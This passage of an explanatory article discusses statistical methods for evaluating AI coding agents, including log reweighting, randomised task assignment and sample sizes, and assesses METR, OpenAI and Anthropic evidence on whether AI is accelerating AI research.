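This works because the software chose at random and recorded the probabilities. In most agent logs, a person chose the model, and nobody knows how likely that choice was. An analyst can try to estimate the probabilities from the log, but this gives the right answer only if the log includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. That condition fails if, for example, programmers save the expensive model for code they remember as fragile, because the log doesn't record what they remember.

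The method also fails when the old policy never made the choice being evaluated. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, use the term "audit blind spots" for situations that the new policy often encounters but the log barely covers. Collecting more logs under the old policy won't help with situations it never enters. They propose adding a limited number of trials that target the blind spots, which improved estimates in two simple simulated environments and on recorded driving data. They did not test this on language-model agents, but a team can apply the same idea informally by concentrating its replays on kinds of task that the old setup rarely handled.

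Replacing the agent itself is harder still, because it chooses every action in a session. The session's weight is the product of the weights for all its steps. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 logged actions, the session gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. If it is half as likely, the weight is about a millionth, so one heavily weighted session can determine almost the whole estimate.

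In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found weights spanning roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on tasks such as online shopping. They gave the standard reweighting method the exact probabilities under the old model, which a team using a commercial model usually can't get. The method still tended to rank the agents in the wrong order, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.61 with the true ranking.

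Liu and colleagues instead trained a model to simulate how the environment would respond to a new agent, and the average correlation rose to 0.82. But in most of their tests, they ranked only five versions of an agent, made by replacing some of its actions with random ones. Distinguishing a version that acts at random half the time from one that never does is much easier than choosing between two good setups. The method also produces only a ranking, so a team can't use it to estimate how many points it would gain.

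### Letting chance choose the setup for live work

Replay leaves out the user, who may write different requests, notice mistakes sooner or give up less often with the new setup. A team can include these effects by randomly assigning live tasks to the old or new setup.

The user adds the task to an intake list, with its type and a guess at how long it will take, before a script reveals which setup to use. If people know the setup beforehand, they may save difficult tasks for the one they prefer.

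Assigning tasks in blocks keeps the groups similar, so neither setup can end up with most of the hard work by chance. For every four bug fixes, for example, the script randomly assigns two to the old setup and two to the new one. It assigns new features in separate blocks.

Sometimes people will use the wrong setup, perhaps because the assigned one is failing and the deadline is close. The analyst should still count the task under the setup it was randomly assigned. Moving such tasks would shift the old setup's worst tasks to the new one, and dropping them would remove those tasks from the comparison. Either would undo the benefit of random assignment. The comparison then measures the effect of being assigned the new setup, which is slightly smaller than the effect of always using it.

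### How many tasks it takes

For two success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the approximate number of tasks needed for each setup is:

tasks per setup = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.45/0.01 = 353, and a slightly more precise version gives 356. The team therefore needs about 355 tasks per setup.

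This assumes independent tasks. In practice it is often easier to assign a whole session to one setup, and tasks in the same session tend to succeed or fail together because they share a project and a user. The required number then grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (tasks per session − 1) × correlation within sessions

With ten tasks per session and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The team now needs about 675 tasks per setup, or 1,350 in total. At 40 tasks a week, that takes about 34 weeks:

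| Success rates | Tasks per setup | Weeks, assigning single tasks | Weeks, assigning sessions of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 4 | 8 |
| 60% and 70% | 355 | 18 | 34 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 74 | 140 |

Few models stay current for eight months. Opus 4.7, for example, came out in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The team would probably have stopped using both models by the time it knew which was better.

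### What a small team can still learn

A small trial can rule out large effects. In 2025 the programmer Mike Judge estimated how long each of his tasks would take by hand, then flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI. After six weeks he had no statistically significant result. Kling's *AI and Software Productivity* quotes his estimate that he would need another four months of data to learn whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down. But according to jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), his tasks took a median of 21% longer with AI, and he could say with confidence that it wasn't making him twice as fast.

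A team may also need less certainty to choose a setup than to publish a claim about it. If the true success rates are 60% and 70% and each setup gets 40 tasks over two weeks, the better setup will be ahead about 80% of the time and behind about 14% of the time. Picking the leader is reasonable when the two cost the same and switching back is easy. Reporting that the new setup is 10 points better requires more data, because the margin of error after 40 tasks each is about ±21 points.

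Assigning single tasks instead of sessions nearly halves the time in the table. The analyst can also adjust for an early guess at each task's length. If the guesses correlate at 0.6 with the times people actually take, this removes about 0.6² = 36% of the variance, so a comparison of times needs about a third fewer tasks. For a few weeks, the team could also send each new request to both setups in separate copies of the project, and have the user choose between the results without knowing which setup produced which. This combines the precision of pairing with real requests, but doubles the computing needed.

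Small teams should also choose questions whose answers will last. For example, whether an agent works better with a short or long instruction file may still matter after the next model arrives, although the team would have to check whether the answer has changed.

### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the best-known randomised study of AI and programming. In this study, METR compared working with AI to working without it. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

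Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer. By chance, those tasks were also slightly harder, according to forecasts the developers had made before the coin toss. Adjusting for this difference, which the researchers could not have done without the forecasts, reduced the figure to 19%.

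Listing the tasks in advance also determined what counted as output. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so a study that measured output by lines of code might have reported a large productivity gain.

Becker and colleagues caution against applying the result to other settings. They found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of those projects contributed to the slowdown. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that the effect of AI varies between groups of people as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeat studies could find anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase, even with the same AI tools.

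### The second study, and the tasks that never entered it

In August 2025, METR began a larger study with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first study. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong.

| Group | Estimated change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
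|---|---|---|
| Developers in the first study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| The 10 who returned for the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| The 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the study doesn't establish a speed-up. According to METR (2026), AI probably was making developers faster by then, and the true gain was larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% withheld some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

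Random assignment can't correct for bias in which tasks people submit, because it happens after they choose them. Suppose a developer has 90 tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and 10 that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 380 hours to 191, a reduction of about 50%. If she withholds the 10 long tasks, even a perfect experiment will show a reduction of only 5%. Adding thousands more tasks chosen the same way would narrow the confidence interval around 5% but wouldn't move it closer to 50%.

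There is some evidence that the bias runs in this direction. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. If the withheld tasks were mostly of this kind, leaving them out lowered the estimate, but we can't tell by how much because the most extreme ones never entered the data.

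The tasks that developers abandoned when they had to work without AI cause a different problem. They dropped out after random assignment, so the two groups are no longer alike. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, the remaining work without AI would look faster than it should, which would again hide some of AI's benefit.

A team comparing two agents faces a milder form of the same problem, since either setup is better than none. But if people strongly prefer the new model, they may leave urgent tasks off the intake list to make sure they can use that model. Transcripts that match no task on the list show how much is missing.

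### How METR proposes to change the design

METR listed several alternatives, each with drawbacks. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to follow the rules. METR thinks cutting pay from $150 an hour in the first study to $50 in the second made selection effects worse. But a short experiment can't cover long projects, and it costs more per hour of data.

Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove their reason to withhold particular tasks. It would also drive away more of the developers who dislike working without AI, and it is less precise. With 14 tasks per developer, about the average in the second study, and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's tasks, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3.

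METR also plans to use questionnaires, tests of agents working alone, and observational data such as transcripts. Its study of staff transcripts, published the same month, is an example of the last. These methods don't require anyone to give up AI, but they also lack a randomised comparison of working with and without it.

If everyone gets the same fixed task, participants can't withhold tasks from the study. METR tried this in a pilot in November 2026, comparing the newer model Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.6 so that nobody had to work without AI. It randomly assigned each participant one of the models and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is the source of the 1.8-fold speed-up mentioned earlier. However, the result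 covers only one kind of work, and a model that is good at speeding up programs may offer a smaller advantage on a vague request in an old codebase.

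## Judging companies' claims drawn from their own agent logs

Readers of an AI company's report usually get a few percentages from logs they will never see, while a team that runs its own trial can check every step. People use these percentages to judge how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this speedup. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. A claim like this needs evidence for both the rate of progress and AI's role in causing it.

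### OpenAI's research sessions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, examines sessions in which the company's researchers used coding agents. An agent acting as a judge looked for evidence of how each task ended and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI updated the figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

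| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied by kind of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models.

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The September chart of success rates over time leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Even if each figure for the shorter tasks came from only 50 sessions by 50 different users, the 23-point rise would be 2.5 times its standard error.

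### Could something else have doubled the rate?

The September charts exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose the November figures do too, and that 90% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March had a known outcome. A 23% success rate then means about 21 successes per 100 tasks. With the same 21 successes in October, the rate would reach 46% only if the share of tasks with a known outcome fell to 45% and all the newly uncertain tasks would otherwise have counted as failures. A fall to 75% would add about 5 points. A fall to 45% seems unlikely, and OpenAI could rule it out by publishing the number of uncertain tasks each month.

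Researchers' choices about what to delegate could have a larger effect. Monitoring and technical help were among the uses that grew most between January and August. Suppose the two-to-four-hour tasks were all either as easy as monitoring (79% success) or as hard as serving code (25% success), and the agents never improved. If the share of easy tasks rose from zero to 39%, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46%. That shift is extreme, but one from 10% to 25% would still add 8 percentage points.

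The mix of tasks can also shift towards harder work. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length removes some of the effect of this shift, and correcting for the kind of task within each group would remove more.

The time estimates may have changed as well. If newer agents write more code for the same request, the judge may estimate that a person would have needed longer. Suppose October's estimates were twice as long as March's would have been for the same tasks. October's "four-to-eight-hour" tasks would then be like March's two-to-four-hour tasks, which succeeded 23% of the time. This would explain 10 of the 22 points by which the success rate for longer tasks rose.

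OpenAI also notes that its available computing power has grown. This matters most for another of its measures, experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August. Researchers with twice the computing power can run twice as many experiments of the same size without help from agents.

More computing power could also raise the success rate, if agents use it to try harder at each task. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and OpenAI put the median at $2,400 in November. An agent that succeeds on 23% of independent attempts, and can always recognise a correct one, would succeed on 1 − 0.77² = 41% of tasks with two attempts and 54% with three. Extra computing power could therefore produce the whole rise, but only under generous assumptions, because repeated attempts at a task often fail for the same reason and agents can't always tell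 which attempt worked.

Another possible cause is that researchers step in less often. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary. If agents could have completed 35% of these tasks alone all along, but researchers intervened in 63% of those cases in March, the measured rate would have been 13%. It would then have risen to 35% once researchers left the agents alone, perhaps just because they were running more agents at once. However, OpenAI also reported in September that success rates generally rose from January to July, and those rates appear to include tasks completed with help, so fewer interventions are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

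The judge may also be more lenient towards the failures of stronger agents, although counting only tasks with a known outcome should limit this. During the period, OpenAI also temporarily shut down the system that ran its training environments, on 20 July, and restored it with tighter restrictions, so teams had to reorganise their work.

Most of these explanations could double the rate alone only with an extreme change, but several moderate changes together could account for much of the rise. The agents probably did improve, since both groups of tasks show large gains, but the published percentages don't show by how much.

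Even a precise success rate would not show how much faster research is going. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

### Measuring the models instead

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at research results, namely how quickly Anthropic's models improve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to models and free usage (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

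The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. To look for acceleration, the analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9.

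METR's estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Researchers' choices about which tasks to delegate can't bias this figure directly, because the benchmarks don't come from their logs. But most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

The estimate also depends on how the analyst handles the data and which models are included. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone with only the public models could instead see a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, with no lasting change in pace.

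### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. If AI accounted for only 50% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be 1.45 times the old rate.

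The 80% applies only to the pace in October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, so it would be wrong to credit AI with 80% of all the extra progress since then.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That removes one rival explanation, but it doesn't show that AI accounts for most of what remains. METR saw much more evidence, including data on each stage of training, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speed-ups and its forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, says the reasons for crediting AI were among the redactions.

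Full access would not have settled the question either. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to weigh it.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong offers a rival explanation. The writer points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and that nobody credited coding agents because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic had no such speed-up in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because it benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason by rewarding good results.

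The public data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges. METR also allows for this explanation, since it gives other factors a larger role at the start. The disagreement is over why progress has stayed fast. OpenAI's pace stayed high after 2024 without much help from agents, so a year of fast progress at Anthropic is not enough to show that AI is sustaining it.

Redactions can also hide how close a company is to a threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"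 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public would have learned more from an estimate with an interval than from a statement that the speedup was below 2.

### Asking the staff

Companies can also ask employees how much AI helps them. Anthropic cited such a survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one answer would change the result by 5 percentage points.

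METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The conclusion could be right even though Anthropic's evidence for it was weak.

In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for the exact wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. Without the wording, readers can't tell whether "four times" refers to speed, the amount of work or its value. In METR's survey of technical workers, people gave very different answers for speed and value.

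### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR works out what this might imply about researchers' total output. The note gives his own opinions, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

The simplest version uses Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

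output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If it was half, and AI helped with nothing else, eight times as much code means 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as much output. Kwa then changes the assumptions:

| Assumption | Increase in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| Each line is as useful as before, and coding used to take half the time | 2.83 times |
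| The same, but it is harder or easier to substitute code for other work | 2.75 to 2.91 times |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code | 2.33 to 2.66 times |
| The same, and AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.84 to 2.08 times |
| As in the first row, but AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.22 times |

The second row varies little because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is of limited use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding. To still produce eight times as much code, they must code about 23 times as fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, they'll spend more time coding, so they only need to code about 5 times as fast. Researchers would now be spending 17% of their time coding in the first case and 83% in the second, so Anthropic could help distinguish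 between them by publishing the actual share.

The result is much more sensitive to *β*, which Kwa fixes at half for simplicity. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, output doubles, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If they spent a quarter, output grows by a factor of about 1.7.

The 1.83 in the fourth row is a rough estimate from METR's trial in early 2025, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the eightfold rise in code per person. Output had reached 2.5 times the old level by late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters.

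Some of the new code may also be barely useful, like a tool METR staff made to diagram a project's tasks. The formula assumes that people divide their time sensibly, but they may write more code just because coding has become more fun.

The definition of a contributor can also affect the average. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months, so the average eventually rises if people who write little code stop writing it, just as a success rate rises when less successful users leave. Kwa thinks this effect is unlikely to be large. His central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

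That doesn't mean AI progress was 2.5 times as fast, because research also requires computing power. One formula Kwa cites raises the increase in labour to the power 0.55, so a 2.5-fold increase would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under this formula, researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research.

Cotra calculates that a much larger increase is needed. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, she reasons, better methods must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also become harder to find as progress speeds up, which brings her estimate to about 10 times.

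She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but such self-reports are weak support. One person estimates that a doubling requires researchers to be 3.5 times as productive, while another at the same organisation estimates 10 times. Given this disagreement, even an accurate measure of researchers' productivity would not show how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI.

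### What a report should disclose

Companies will keep some evidence secret, but they can still explain what is missing. METR's assessment, for example, includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. To check a claim based on agent logs, an outsider needs:

- the number of tasks, sessions and people behind each figure, and the rule for what counts as one task
- the number of uncertain outcomes in each period, and the success rate if all of them were failures
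- success rates by kind of task and estimated length in both periods, with the number of tasks in each group
- the judge model's version and instructions, and its error rates against human labels in each period
- the number of successes that involved human help
- a dated list of changes in models, computing power, staff and security rules
- the exact wording of any survey question, and how many people received it and answered
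- a range for any share of the improvement credited to AI, the other explanations considered, and whether the conclusion depends on redacted evidence
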